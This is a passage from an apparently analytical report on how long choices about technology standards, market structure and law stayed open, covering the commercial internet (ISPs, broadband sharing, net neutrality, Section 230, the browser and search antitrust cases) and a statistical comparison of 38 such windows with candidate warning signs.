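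*History of Computer Communications*, in its appendix on market research (Appendix A), gives yearly sales in the two categories in millions of dollars. The last column is calculated from those figures.

| Year | Data exchanges | Local area networks | Networks' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 45 | 63 | 58% |
| 1983 | 77 | 152 | 66% |
| 1984 | 119 | 326 | 73% |
| 1985 | 143 | 593 | 81% |
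| 1986 | 86 | 913 | 91% |
| 1987 | 82 | 1,675 | 95% |
| 1988 | 80 | 2,820 | 97% |

According to *History of Computer Communications*, the contest was over by 1986. Sales of data exchanges had tripled in the previous three years, so their makers might have thought business was good even though their market share was shrinking.

This contest was probably quicker because each company could decide for itself. An office with a local area network was unaffected if the firm next door bought a data exchange. Buyers' needs were also shifting from connecting terminals to a central computer to connecting computers with each other, which favoured local area networks. Because companies could choose independently, rival types of network could also coexist. Ethernet kept about 59% of local network shipments from 1986 to 1988, while the share of IBM's token ring, introduced in 1986, rose from 4.5% to 15.5%.

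Local networks also helped TCP/IP. Universities and research institutes that installed Ethernet often ran TCP/IP on it, and firms with several local networks then wanted to connect them. *The Business of Internetworking* (2022) credits start-ups such as 3Com and Cisco with meeting that demand, and argues that histories of the internet give too much credit to government funding and universities.

### Dating the internet's windows

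| Choice | Closing date | Demonstration clock | Service clock | When it reopened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP/IP or OSI | 1994–1995 | 22–23 years | 5–6 years | Still settled |
| IPv4 or IPv6 | None | – | – | – |
| Local area networks or data exchanges | 1986 | 10 years | 6 years | Still settled |

The window for choosing between TCP/IP and OSI closed in 1994 if it ended when European governments dropped their OSI-only policies, or in 1995 if it ended when the United States dropped its OSI requirement. Measured from the ARPANET's first public demonstration in 1972, the window lasted 22 to 23 years. Starting in 1977, when ARPA first used TCP to link three different networks, would shorten it by five years. Measured from the start of public service in 1989, when a Massachusetts company began selling internet access, it lasted 5 to 6 years. Starting in 1975, when the first public packet network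 opened in the United States, would give 19 to 20 years, although that network did not use TCP/IP.

The local network clocks start with the published description of Ethernet in 1976 and its first sales in 1980.

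## Internet providers and platforms: rules for a commercial network

While OSI was losing its last government backers, the American government was leaving the internet to private companies. On 30 April 1995, the National Science Foundation closed the backbone it had paid for, the long-distance network that joined universities and regional networks. Nobody had yet settled who could sell access, what legal duties companies would have when they carried or stored other people's messages, or which firms would control browsers and search engines.

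### From thousands of providers to one or two

The foundation helped pay for four exchange points where commercial backbones could pass traffic to one another, and it gradually reduced its subsidies to the regional networks as they moved to private carriers. In 1994 Senator Daniel Inouye of Hawaii proposed a bill, never enacted, to reserve up to a fifth of telecommunications network capacity for schools, libraries and other non-profit users, much as the Wagner–Hatfield amendment would have done for radio.

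An internet provider was cheap to start because customers' computers reached it by dialling an ordinary telephone number. In autumn 1996 North America had 3,068 providers, twice as many as seven months earlier, according to figures collected by the computer scientist Henning Schulzrinne. The average provider had 13 employees, 1,844 users and 199 telephone lines, so about nine users shared each line. It took in roughly $29 a month per user.

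The number of internet providers rose from about 1,400 in early 1996 to 3,000 a year later and 4,000 by mid-1997, according to counts by the trade magazine Boardwatch that are repeated in the encyclopedia entry *Internet Service Provider (ISP)*. The growth surprised some forecasters. *ISP consolidation* (Fleming, 1996), a message to a network engineers' mailing list, quotes a study that expected the number to start falling in early 1997 and reach about 200 by 2000. Another engineer in the discussion objected that a shake-out could not come until growth levelled off. Small telephone exchanges had also survived by signing up new customers.

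Downes and Greenstein (2000), in *Universal Access and Local Commercial Internet Markets*, mapped 40,000 local dial-up numbers from autumn 1997 and found that over 92% of Americans had easy access to a competitive market with several internet providers.

The Telecommunications Act of February 1996 was mainly about local telephone service and had little to do with this boom. Internet providers were simply customers of the telephone companies, and since 1983 the FCC had exempted them from the per-minute fees that long-distance carriers paid. The Act made the established local companies connect with rivals, sell them service at wholesale prices, and rent them parts of the network, including the wire into a customer's home. In return, the regional Bell companies could sell long-distance calls once they had opened their local markets. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) counts more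 than 100 FCC rulemakings and other actions to carry out the Act.

These sharing rules became important to internet providers when broadband arrived. DSL, the telephone companies' version, sends data over a telephone wire at higher frequencies than a voice uses, so one wire can carry both. In 1999 the FCC ordered the companies to rent out the high frequencies separately, which let a small firm sell DSL to people who kept their existing telephone service. Few people had broadband then. ClickZ's *5 Million US Consumers Go Online in Q1* (2000) reports 46.7 million dial-up customers, 2.3 million with cable and under 200,000 with DSL.

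The FCC and the courts removed most of these duties between 2002 and 2005:

- In March 2002 the FCC classified cable internet access as an "information service", which freed cable companies from the duties of a telephone company.
- In May 2002 a federal appeals court overturned the rule on sharing DSL lines, partly because the FCC had ignored competition from cable.
- In June 2005 the Supreme Court upheld the cable decision by six votes to three, against a challenge from Brand X, a small Californian provider.
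- In August 2005 the FCC gave telephone companies' broadband the same exemption.

The leading independent DSL companies, NorthPoint, Rhythms and Covad, had already filed for bankruptcy in 2001 after investors lost interest in telecommunications. Rivals could still rent whole copper wires from phone companies in many places after 2005, but cable companies never had to share their lines.

In 2014 the FCC's chairman, Tom Wheeler, said that three-quarters of American homes had no choice of provider for fixed service at 25 megabits a second, including almost a fifth that could not get it at all. At much lower speeds, most people could choose between only two companies. The 1997 figures were for dial-up, but the change in definition can't explain such a large loss of choice. Mergers had also reduced the seven regional telephone companies from the break-up of AT&T to three by the end of 2006, one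 of which had bought AT&T and taken its name. Brookings concludes that large companies prevailed in the thirty years since the Act.

France, Britain and Japan kept requiring their telephone companies to rent lines to competitors, and some of those competitors, such as Free in France, became large broadband companies. American regulators had a reason to act differently, since cable already reached most homes and they expected two competing networks to be enough.

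### Net neutrality

Dial-up customers could easily switch providers if theirs blocked a website, but many broadband customers could not. Attention therefore turned to how the remaining companies treated traffic. Net neutrality is the principle that an internet provider should handle all lawful traffic alike, without blocking or slowing some websites or charging others for priority.

| FCC decision | What happened to it |
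|---|---|
| 2008: orders the cable company Comcast to stop interfering with file-sharing | A court overturned it in 2010 |
| 2010: bans blocking and unreasonable discrimination | A court struck down most of it in 2014 |
| 2015: reclassifies broadband as a telecommunications service and adopts stronger rules | A court upheld it in 2016, and the FCC voted to repeal it in 2017 |
| 2017: returns broadband to the "information service" category | A court upheld most of it in 2019, and the FCC reversed it in 2024 |
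| 2024: restores the 2015 approach | A court suspended it that August and struck it down in January 2025 |

The 1996 Act defined both categories of service without saying which one covered broadband. From 1984, courts generally accepted any reasonable agency reading of an unclear law, so the FCC could reclassify broadband whenever its majority changed. The 2015, 2017 and 2024 decisions all passed 3–2 along party lines. In June 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to interpret such laws for themselves, and the January 2025 ruling then held that broadband is an information service.

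That ruling makes it hard for a future FCC to bring the rules back, so supporters probably need an act of Congress. The dispute also continues in the states, where California's 2018 net neutrality law is still in force.

### Section 230

Websites got a lasting rule much sooner. In 1991 a federal court in New York ruled that the online service CompuServe was not responsible for a defamatory newsletter it had distributed without reviewing it. In 1995 a New York state court ruled that Prodigy, a competing service, could be sued as the publisher of its users' messages, partly because it screened them for offensive content. A company could therefore become liable for its users' messages by trying to moderate them.

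Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden wrote Section 230 in response. The House adopted the proposal by 420 votes to 4, and it became law as part of the 1996 Act. Section 230 does not treat a service as the publisher of what its users post, and it allows the service to remove material in good faith. Someone defamed on a forum can sue the person who wrote the message but generally not the forum's owner. Public debate centred on a ban on indecent material in the same part of the Act, and the Supreme Court struck down that ban in 1997. Later that year a federal appeals court read Section 230 broadly in a case against America Online, and other courts followed.

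Congress wrote Section 230 into a statute, an advantage net neutrality never had. A three-vote majority at the FCC could not repeal it, and any website could rely on it in court without help from a regulator. This fits Pierson's point that political systems make it harder to change a rule than to keep one. It also helped that in 1996 online companies were small and no strong industry stood to lose. Net neutrality, by contrast, set telephone and cable companies against large websites from the start, and both sides could afford to keep fighting.

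Section 230 now has powerful opponents, but they disagree about what is wrong with it. The U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), a bill to repeal it, was introduced with ten sponsors, five from each party. The Office of Senator Dick Durbin (2025) presents repeal as a way for people harmed online, especially children, to sue. The Office of Rep. Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican with a similar bill in the House, complains that the companies censor by removing too much. Both bills went to committee. Defenders of the law include the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Its post *On Its 30th Birthday, Section 230 Remains The Lynchpin For Users' Speech* (2026) argues that critics' anger at large companies is legitimate but aimed at the wrong law.

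Congress has narrowed the protection once, in 2018, for sites that facilitate sex trafficking. The general rule has lasted a decade longer than the twenty-year test requires.

### Netscape and Microsoft

Netscape released its web browser, Navigator, in late 1994 and soon had most of the market. Microsoft saw it as a threat to Windows, which people bought largely because so many programs ran on it, an indirect network effect. Navigator ran on several operating systems, so if programmers began writing for the browser instead, customers would have less reason to choose Windows.

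Microsoft launched Internet Explorer in 1995. It gave the browser away, built it into Windows, stopped computer makers from removing it, and persuaded America Online to favour it. The Justice Department and twenty states sued Microsoft in May 1998, and its browser rival Netscape agreed to sell itself to America Online that November. In June 2000 a judge ordered Microsoft split in two. A year later the appeals court cancelled the split but agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly in operating systems. The Justice Department settled in November 2001 for limits on Microsoft's conduct.

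Explorer had more than 90% of the browser market soon afterwards, but its lead lasted little more than a decade. Mozilla, a project that grew out of Netscape, released Firefox in 2004, and Google released Chrome in 2008. By one widely used count, Chrome overtook Explorer in 2012, so the browser contest does not count as closed. Browsers are easy to replace because they all read the same kinds of web page. A user who switches loses very little, unlike a company that changes its operating system and has to replace its programs.

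### Google and the default setting

Switching search engines is even easier than switching browsers, yet Google's share of American searches rose from 80% in 2009 to nearly 90% in 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had kept its monopoly illegally, mainly through contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) presents the government's side, but it quotes his findings at length.

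Google began paying Apple to be the exclusive default search engine in 2005, when Google feared Yahoo might take its place. Apple asked for more freedom in 2009 and 2012, but Google refused to share revenue without exclusivity. By 2021 Google was paying $26.3 billion a year for such agreements, which covered about half of American searches. Few users changed the default, and many did not know they could.

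A search engine also improves with use, because it learns which pages answer a question when people click one result and ignore another. It needs a very large sample to learn this for rarely asked questions. Google trained one part of its ranking system on thirteen months of data, an amount that Microsoft's Bing would have needed more than seventeen years to collect. That ratio of about sixteen to one is close to the ratio of their market shares, about 90% and 6%. Better results brought in more users and advertising, and the revenue paid for the next round of default contracts. A start-up called Neeva built a search engine that could answer 60% of queries itself, but it closed within four years, partly because it could not get efficient distribution.

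Google argues in its appeal that it won fairly. According to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*, the company says Apple and Mozilla chose it because it gave their users the best experience and earned them the most money. That may be true of any single contract, but Mehta objected to the cumulative effect of long, exclusive deals, which denied competitors the users they needed to improve.

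The judge's remedies of September 2025, which he put into a final judgment that December, were meant to reopen the market without breaking up Google. Google may still pay to be the default, but its contracts cannot be exclusive, and partners must be able to change the default every year. Google must also give qualified competitors some of its search data and supply them with search results and ads for five years. A competitor can use those results for up to 40% of its queries in the first year. The limit then falls, to encourage competitors to build their own engines. The rules also cover generative AI products, because the judge saw those products as a possible threat to Google's position.

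Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome or to ban payments for default status. He accepted that a payment ban could stimulate competition, but thought it might hurt phone makers and browser companies that depend on the money. In February 2026 the Justice Department and the states appealed against the decision on payments but not the one on Chrome. Google is appealing against both the finding that it broke the law and the remedies. The two sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, but the court had not set a date when the department filed its brief on 21 October. In that brief the department warns that "a window of opportunity may well close" if a payment ban comes too late.

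The history of these cases gives the department some reason to worry. The government sued Microsoft less than four years after Navigator appeared and still could not save Netscape. It sued Google fifteen years after the first exclusive contract with Apple, and the appeals will run past that arrangement's twenty-first year. American agencies have also failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

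### Did old rules or light rules keep the internet open?

Many people credit the early internet's growth to light regulation, with good evidence. Providers and websites needed no licence, Section 230 protected them from lawsuits, and President Clinton's administration said in 1997 that the private sector should lead. Brookings argues in its essay on the telephone's anniversary that this view confuses the outcome with its origins. It credits earlier decisions, including the 1956 settlement with AT&T, IBM's 1969 decision to sell software separately from its computers, open technical standards, and equal access to the telephone network.

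The 1956 settlement's effect on the internet is easier to trace than that of IBM's 1969 decision. The settlement kept AT&T out of the computer business, so the company licensed its Unix operating system cheaply to universities, and Berkeley's version of Unix later spread TCP/IP. IBM's decision helped independent software firms but affected the internet only indirectly. IBM also made the change itself, under threat of an antitrust case that the government dropped in 1982.

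The history of internet access is the strongest evidence for the Brookings argument. Dial-up providers could operate almost without regulation because regulators controlled the telephone companies whose lines the providers used. Once the FCC freed the owners of broadband lines from similar control, most homes were left with one or two providers. The light-regulation account is more convincing for websites, where no equivalent of the telephone line stood between a new service and its users.

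Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, adds that the internet's publicly designed protocols gave the American state lasting influence after business took over. The net neutrality dispute suggests this influence was limited, since the government could not keep a rule for internet providers in place for more than a few years. Open protocols also did not prevent Google from dominating search, because they do not govern who holds the data on what people search for.

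### Dating the commercial internet's windows

| Choice (United States) | Closing date | Demonstration clock | Service clock | When it reopened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public or private backbone | 1995 | 23 years | 6 years | Still settled |
| Sharing broadband lines with rival providers | 2005 | 33 years | 16 years | Still settled |
| Websites' liability for users' posts | 1996–1997 | 24–25 years | 7–8 years | Still settled |
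| Net neutrality | None | – | – | – |
| Dominant browser | None | – | – | – |
| Dominant search engine | None | – | – | – |

The periods measured here start in 1972 and 1989, as they did for TCP/IP. Cable companies began selling broadband only in the mid-1990s, so the choice about sharing their lines stayed open for about ten years. The 2005 result has just passed the twenty-year test, because the FCC's net neutrality orders of 2015 and 2024 did not bring back line sharing. Either the Act settled websites' liability in 1996 or the America Online ruling did in 1997.

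The search market has not locked in, because Microsoft still funds Bing and the courts may yet change the market. By a looser test, it locked in during 2009, when Yahoo agreed to replace its own search engine with Microsoft's, fifteen years after the first full-text web search engines opened to the public in 1994.

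## How long the windows lasted

The case studies date 38 choices. Six of them, including the choice of a dominant search engine, have never closed. The other 32 closed after 0 to 66 years of commercial service.

In the table, dates and lengths before a slash use the demonstration clock, and those after it use the service clock. For a window that never closed, the table gives its age in 2026. The exception is the contest over American second-generation phones, which is counted from the end of the FCC's main auction in 1995 to the closure of the CDMA networks in 2022. The count for browsers and search engines starts in 1994, when they reached the public, and the count for IPv6 starts with its specification. The last column gives the time until the choice reopened, or until 2026 if the entry has a plus sign.

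| Choice | Kind | Opened | Closed | Years open | Settled by | Years it stood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-distance current, US | Standard | 1879 / 1882 | 1892–1896 | 13–17 / 10–14 | Merger and patent pool | About 60 |
| City current, New York | Standard | 1879 / 1882 | 1928 | 49 / 46 | The utility | 98+ |
| Frequency, Germany | Standard | 1879 / 1882 | 1900–1914 | 21–35 / 18–32 | Custom, then engineers' association | 112–126+ |
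| Frequency, US | Standard | 1879 / 1882 | 1919–1948 | 40–69 / 37–66 | Sales, then a regulator | 78–107+ |
| Plugs, Britain | Standard | 1879 / 1882 | 1947 | 68 / 65 | Committee | 79+ |
| Plugs, worldwide | Standard | 1879 / 1882 | Never | 147 / 144 | – | – |
| Television format, Britain | Standard | 1926 / 1936 | 1937 | 11 / under 1 | Official trial | 27 |
| Black-and-white format, US | Standard | 1926 / 1941 | 1941 | 15 / 0 | Committee and regulator | 46 |
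| FM band, US | Standard | 1935 / 1941 | 1945–1948 | 10–13 / 4–7 | Regulator | 78–81+ |
| Colour system, US | Standard | 1928 / 1951 | 1953 | 25 / 2 | Committee and regulator | 34 |
| AM stereo, US | Standard | 1977 / 1982 | 1993 | 16 / 11 | Congress and regulator | 33+ |
| HDTV, US | Standard | 1981 / 1998 | 1996 | 15 / before service | Committee and regulator | 21 |
| HDTV, Japan | Standard | 1981 / 1991 | 2007 (provisional) | 26 / 16 | Switch to digital | 19+ |
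| Second-generation phones, Europe | Standard | 1986 / 1992 | 1987 | Under 1 / before service | Operators and ministers | 11 for new networks, 20+ for existing ones |
| Second-generation phones, US | Standard | – / 1995 | Never | – / 27 | – | – |
| Fourth-generation phones, US | Standard | – / 2008 | 2011 (provisional) | – / 3 | Operators | 15+ |
| TCP/IP or OSI | Standard | 1972 / 1989 | 1994–1995 | 22–23 / 5–6 | Users, then governments | 31–32+ |
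| IPv4 or IPv6 | Standard | – / 1995 | Never | – / 31 | – | – |
| Local networks or data exchanges | Standard | 1976 / 1980 | 1986 | 10 / 6 | Sales | 40+ |
| Telephones, US: public or private | Market | 1876 / 1877 | 1919 | 43 / 42 | Federal government | 107+ |
| Telephones, US: one company or several | Market | 1876 / 1877 | 1921–1924 | 45–48 / 44–47 | Congress and mergers | 45–48 |
| Telephones, Britain: public or private | Market | 1876 / 1879 | 1912 | 36 / 33 | State purchase | 72 |
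| Electricity, US: regulated local monopoly | Market | 1879 / 1882 | 1907–1916 | 28–37 / 25–34 | State laws | 62–71 |
| Electricity, Britain: national or local | Market | 1879 / 1882 | 1948 | 69 / 66 | Parliament | 42 |
| Radio, US: commercial or large non-profit share | Market | 1915 / 1920 | 1928–1934 | 13–19 / 8–13 | Regulator, then Senate | 92–98+ |
| Radio, Britain: one broadcaster or several | Market | 1920 / 1922 | 1922 | Under 3 / before service | Post Office | 33–51 |
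| Radio, Britain: private or public | Market | 1920 / 1922 | 1927 | Nearly 7 / 4 | Government | 28–46 |
| Internet backbone, US: public or private | Market | 1972 / 1989 | 1995 | 23 / 6 | Federal agency | 31+ |
| Dominant browser | Market | – / 1994 | Never | – / 32 | – | – |
| Dominant search engine | Market | – / 1994 | Never | – / 32 | – | – |
| Telephones, Britain: Post Office control | Law | 1876 / 1879 | 1880 | 4 / 1 | Court | 101 |
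| Electricity, US: holding companies | Law | 1879 / 1882 | 1935–1946 | 56–67 / 53–64 | Congress and Supreme Court | 59–70 |
| Electricity, Britain: councils' right to buy | Law | 1879 / 1882 | 1882 | 3 / under 1 | Parliament | 65 |
| Radio, US: private frequencies or licences | Law | 1915 / 1920 | 1927 | 12 / 6 | Congress | 99+ |
| Reserved GSM frequencies, Europe | Law | 1986 / 1992 | 1987 | Under 1 / before service | European Community | 22 |
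| Sharing broadband lines, US | Law | 1972 / 1989 | 2005 | 33 / 16 | Regulator and courts | 21+ |
| Websites' liability, US | Law | 1972 / 1989 | 1996–1997 | 24–25 / 7–8 | Congress and courts | 29–30+ |
| Net neutrality, US | Law | 1972 / 1989 | Never | 54 / 37 | – | – |

Governments, regulators or courts helped settle at least 24 of the 32 closed choices. Seven windows closed before service began or within its first year, and officials or committees settled all seven. Arthur's sales-driven model therefore covers a minority of these cases.

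Half of the closed choices have since reopened, nine of them after more than 40 years.

### Standards, market structure and law

| Kind | Windows | Never closed | Median, service clock | Range of closed windows, service clock | Median, demonstration clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | 19 | 3 | 10–11 years | Before service to 66 years | 22–24 years |
| Market structure | 11 | 2 | 33–34 years | Before service to 66 years | 36–37 years |
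| Legal rules | 8 | 1 | About 7 years | Before service to 64 years | About 18 years |

These medians include the windows that never closed. Without them, the service-clock median for standards falls to about 6 years, because only settled choices remain in the sample.

Hardly any of the market-structure cases fall near their median. The choices about radio and the internet backbone closed within 13 years of the start of service, while those about telephones and electricity took at least 25. The legal median is based on eight cases, one of which, the sharing of broadband lines, could equally count as market structure.

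### McChesney's rule

McChesney writes that a critical juncture "usually lasts no more than one or two decades". He finds two in the American media of the twentieth century. In the first, from 1900 to 1920, critics attacked newspapers for serving their owners and advertisers. The industry responded with professional journalism, which separated editors from owners. No journalism schools existed in 1900, and most of the major ones had opened by 1920. The second, from 1925 to 1935, concerned radio. Two cases, one of twenty years and one of ten, are too few to support a rule about duration.

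Measured from first service, 22 or 23 of the 38 windows closed within twenty years, depending on how one reads the uncertain dates. All 19 closed windows from radio onwards did so, but only three or four of the 13 closed telephone and electricity windows did. Measured from first demonstration, 15 of the 37 windows with usable dates closed within twenty years.

McChesney could fairly reply that he is timing a burst of public argument, not the whole period since an invention. He expects a juncture when at least two of three things coincide: a revolutionary technology, widespread distrust of the media's content, and a political crisis with strong reform movements. Ownership of American telephones was open for 42 years, but the serious attempts to nationalize them came within a few years of 1913. His rule may describe such bursts well, but it is less useful for predicting when the next one will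 start.

### Larger samples

Studies of manufacturing cover more products, though they measure something slightly different. Many look for a dominant design, the product form that most makers in an industry eventually adopt.

Suárez and Utterback (1995), in *Dominant designs and the survival of firms*, compared how long firms lasted in six industries. For each industry, an expert who had not seen the data named the dominant design and the year it reached the market. Suárez and Utterback expected the number of firms to peak around that year, because a standard product lets large factories undercut small ones. They found that the arrival of a dominant design strongly affected firms' survival. Their method dates a design from its introduction, which can be years before rivals abandon competing designs, so it would make many of the windows above look shorter.

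Christensen, Suarez and Utterback (1996), in *Strategies for Survival in Fast-Changing Industries*, studied hard disk drives in more detail. IBM introduced the first in 1956. The design that eventually became standard combined four features, including a sealed housing that IBM brought out in 1973, and the first model with all four appeared in 1983. The number of makers peaked that year at more than 50 and had roughly halved by 1989. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the whole process took about 30 years, with the final convergence spread over a decade. They had data on every firm and model but could not identify a single year in which the window closed.

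In the best-known study of how industries age, the economists Gort and Klepper (1982) examined 46 products and divided a product's life into five stages. At first, newcomers keep entering because people outside the industry know things that its few firms do not. Later the established firms know more, and weaker firms leave. Agarwal (1998), in *Evolutionary trends of industry variables*, collected new data on 31 of those products, added contact lenses and video recorders, and used a directory of American manufacturers to count the makers of each product up to 1991.

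The number of firms reached a clear peak for 26 of the 33 products. Those products were between 5 years old (electric shavers) and 53 years old (gyroscopes and outboard motors) at the peak, with a median of 25. The other seven had not peaked by 1991. If all seven eventually peaked later than the middle product, the median would be 29, so a median that counts each of them only up to its age in 1991 must fall between 25 and 29. Only ten of the 33 products peaked within twenty years.

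A peak in the number of firms is a rough guide to when a window closed. Argyres, Bigelow and Nickerson, in *Dominant designs, innovation shocks, and the follower's dilemma*, argue that firms often start leaving in greater numbers after one product sells unexpectedly well, long before a dominant design appears. Klepper and Simons dispute some of the dominant designs that Utterback and Suárez identified, according to AcaWiki's *Technological extinctions of industrial firms*. Patents suggest a later date for 11 of Agarwal's 20 high-technology products, because patenting peaked after the number of firms had begun to fall.

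Sometimes the standard is set before a product goes on sale, so there is no gap to measure. Funk, in *The Sources and Timing of Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs*, studied semiconductors, computers, recorded music and mobile phones. Makers of stereo records and compact discs held back their products until they had agreed on a standard. Mobile operators also fixed the link between phone and base station before opening their networks, because replacing it later would have cost far more than replacing a record player. Some of the windows above also closed before service began. Funk did not choose his industries at random and warns against generalizing from them.

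Murmann and Frenken (2006), in *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs*, explain why nobody can simply pool these studies. They reviewed every empirical study of dominant designs they could find, and identified six points on which the researchers differed:

- Definition. One pair of researchers required over half of new sales for at least four years, while another author required almost complete adoption.
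- Unit. Some studied whole products, and others studied parts such as a microprocessor.
- Level of detail. The same author dated the dominant car engine to 1902, when petrol beat steam and electricity, and to the 1930s, when the V-8 layout won.
- Sequence. Some thought a dominant design emerges once, and others thought each major invention starts a new contest.
- Cause. Explanations included better engineering, large-scale production, network effects, company strategy and political bargaining.
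- Scope. Some applied the idea to nearly all technologies, and others only to complex manufactured goods or mass markets.

How long the window for American HDTV lasted depends on the definition used. In the table, the window closes in 1996, when the FCC adopted a digital standard. But Funk, in his study of broadcasting, says no dominant design emerged, because the standard allowed 18 picture formats.

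### Have windows shortened?

Some parts of the process have become faster. Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-mover advantage and the speed of competitive entry, 1887-1986*, measured the delay between a product's commercial introduction and the arrival of later competitors for 46 major innovations. The delay fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. They attribute most of the fall to knowledge and skills passing more easily between firms. Buyers have also adopted new products faster. *New Product Diffusion Acceleration* estimates how long 31 consumer durables took to go from 10% to 90% of the households that eventually owned them. The time halved from 13.8 years for a product that reached 5% of households in 1946 to 6.9 years for one that did so in 1980.

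Faster adoption should shorten windows that depend on sales, as in Arthur's model. Faster entry by competitors could lengthen windows by keeping more alternatives available.

The case studies show one clear drop and no steady trend.

| Cases | Windows | Closed within 20 years of service | Median, service clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone and electricity | 14 | 3–4 | 40–44 years |
| Radio and television | 11 | 11 | 4 years |
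| Mobile phones and the internet | 13 | 8 | 7–8 years |

The drop probably has more to do with the kind of technology than with when it appeared. Telephone and electricity companies had to wire one district after another, and many towns made their own decisions, whereas a radio or television regulator could make a decision for a whole country at once.

Comparing only closed windows exaggerates how quickly windows have closed in recent decades. A choice about a service that began in 1989 can pass the twenty-year test only if it closed by 2006, so every confirmed closing in that group took 17 years or less. The slower ones are still open or closed too recently to count. Comparing the share of windows that closed within twenty years avoids most of this problem.

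### Using the table to forecast

Past windows give an estimate of the chance that a choice still open after a technology's first four years on sale will close in the next five. The estimate is the share of past windows still open after four years that closed before the end of the ninth. This example uses the earlier closing date wherever the table gives a range.

| Years of service | Windows open at the start | Closed in the period | Chance of closing |
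|---|---|---|---|
| Before service, or in the first 4 years | 38 | 10 | 26% |
| From 4 to 9 years | 28 | 8 | 29% |
| From 9 to 14 years | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| From 14 to 19 years | 18 | 3 | 17% |

Of the 28 windows that lasted four years, 8 closed within the next five, so the estimated chance of closing in that period is 29%. With the later closing dates, it is 7 of 28, or 25%. Multiplying the chances of staying open through successive periods gives longer forecasts. A window has a 28 in 38 chance of lasting four years and then a 20 in 28 chance of lasting five more, so its chance of still being open after nine years is 53%.

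The six windows that never closed belong in the calculation because they were among the 28. Leaving them out would raise the estimate to 8 ÷ 22, or 36%. Each one is counted until the age at which observation stopped. This method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, is standard for data with unfinished cases. For instance, 14 windows lasted more than 25 years, but four of them never closed and were observed for less than 33. That left ten when the window for British telephone ownership closed after 33 years, so the estimated chance of closing at that age is one in ten. A technology only four years old could be included in the same way.

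The choice of comparison cases changes the answer far more than this adjustment does.

| Comparison cases | Open after 4 years | Closed in the next 5 | Chance of closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All windows, service clock | 28 | 8 | 29% |
| Telephone and electricity, service clock | 12 | 0 | 0% |
| Radio and later, service clock | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| All windows, demonstration clock | 33 | 2 | 6% |
| Agarwal's products, up to the peak in firms | 33 | 1 | 3% |

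The pooled 29% averages two groups that behaved quite differently. The table doesn't show which group a new technology belongs to, so a forecaster has to judge whether it is more like a wired network built town by town or a service whose standard one national body can set. Confusing the two clocks would also be a serious mistake, since the same cases give 29% on one and 6% on the other.

### Selection, overlap and hindsight

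Historians tend to write about technologies that ended up settled, so the sample probably contains too many closed windows. If it missed ten windows that stayed open for at least nine years, the 29% would fall to 21% (8 of 38). The sample omits, for example, the choice between municipal and private electricity in the United States, which never closed. Agarwal's sample of products has a similar bias. She had to drop DDT and cryogenic tanks when makers stopped producing them, and computers because the directory's listings were inconsistent over time. The case studies also include no technology that simply failed.

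Some of the 38 windows are also related, so together they provide less evidence than 38 independent cases would. The eight closings behind the 29% include three about the internet between 1994 and 1997 and three about American radio. GSM appears twice because governments reserved frequencies for the system they had just chosen. Even with 28 fully independent cases, the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 47%. If the 28 cases carried only as much information as 14 independent ones, the range would be roughly 12% to 55%.

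Hindsight is the hardest problem, because the question assumes the forecaster knows the window is open. The table lists the choice between one American telephone company and several as still open in 1881, four years after service began, although Bell's monopoly looked settled at the time. Microsoft's dominance in browsers looked just as settled in 2002.

Researchers disagree about whether people can recognize a dominant design as it emerges. Anderson and Tushman, who devised the test that a design must hold half the market for four years, hold that people can recognize one only in retrospect. George White thought people could identify one early from its technical and commercial qualities, according to Utterback's *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries*.

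## Signs that a window was closing

Closing dates aren't known in advance, so a forecaster needs signs that appear before a window closes and seldom at other times. The table scores seven candidate signs against the 38 choices. Lead time is the time from the sign to the closing date, marked "up to" where the closing date is a range. A miss is a closing that came without the sign. A false alarm is a sign after which the window stayed open for another twenty years or closed in favour of the other side.

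| Sign | Closings it preceded, with lead in years | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A losing standard's sponsor takes up the rival | Long-distance current, up to 4; European phones, under 1; TCP/IP, under 1; fourth-generation phones, 3 | 12 of 16 standards | 2 |
| A gateway appears | Long-distance current, 5–9; British television, under 1; FM band, up to 3 | 13 of 16 standards | 4 |
| The installed base costs too much to replace | Colour television, 3; FM band, up to 2 | 14 of 16 standards | 3 |
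| Leading firms ask to be regulated | US electricity, 9–18; US telephone ownership, 12; US telephone competition, 14–17 | 6 of 9 market structures | None known |
| The number of competitors falls | US telephone competition, 10–13; US radio, 2–8; broadband line sharing, 4 | 7 of 10 market structures | 2 |
| A law turns existing holdings into lasting rights | US telephone competition, up to 3; US electricity, up to 9 | 14 of 16 ownership and legal choices | 2 |
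| A large buyer or government backs one side | Long-distance current, up to 3; US frequency, up to 3; European phones, under 1; TCP/IP, 9–10; fourth-generation phones, 4 | 11 of 16 standards | 5 |

The scores are rough because another reader could classify several cases differently. Historians also write more about warnings that came true, so the real number of false alarms is probably higher.

Even a fairly good sign changes a forecast only moderately. About 29% of windows that were open after four years of service closed in the next five. Suppose a sign appears in 40% of the windows that will close in that period and in 20% of the others. Seeing it would raise the estimated chance of closing from 29% to 45%.

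### Sponsors that change sides

Users and manufacturers depend on a standard's main sponsor for equipment and improvements, so they have good reason to abandon the standard when the sponsor does. GE inherited Edison's direct-current business in 1892 but was soon making alternating-current equipment. Qualcomm gave up its own fourth-generation system in 2008, three years before Sprint decided to move to LTE.

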